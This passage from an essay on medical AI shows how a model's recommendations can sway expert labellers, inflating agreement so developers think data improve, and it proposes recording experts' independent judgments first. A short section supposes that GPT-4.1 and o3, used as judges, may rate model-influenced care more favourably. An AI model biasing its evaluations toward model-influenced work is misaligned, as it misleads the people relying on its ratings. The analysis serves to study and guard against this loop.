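Suppose specialists split 60/40 for plan A, the model always recommends plan A, and 30% of those who favour plan B go along with it when they label. Plan A's share of the labels rises to 72%. If the specialists defer only while labelling and keep their own views, each round starts from the same 60/40 split and the share stays at 72%. If those who deferred come to favour plan A, and 30% of the remaining dissenters switch in each later round, the share rises to 80% and then 86%. In that case, the chance that two random specialists agree rises from 52% before the model's influence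 to 76%, and the developer thinks the data are getting better.

Some evidence supports the separate links. Doctors do change their diagnoses after seeing a model's, and trainees in a study by He and colleagues kept what they had learned after the AI was gone. But what those trainees learned was mostly correct, and nobody seems to have followed a group of experts and a model through several rounds of labelling and retraining.

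Using models as judges could strengthen the loop. In the primary care study with the AI adviser, GPT-4.1 and o3 also rated the clinicians' work. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% in o3's, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The larger reductions could mean that the models rated more consistently, or that they rated care more favorably when another model had influenced it.

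Later outcomes, such as biopsy results, can correct a model's factual errors even when experts have adopted them. For a choice between defensible plans, the developer has to preserve the experts' independent answers. The simplest way is to record each expert's judgment before they see the model's and note whether they then change it. That doesn't help if years of using models have already shaped the expert's first answer. Labels from before doctors used these models are free of that influence, but they can't cover treatments introduced since.
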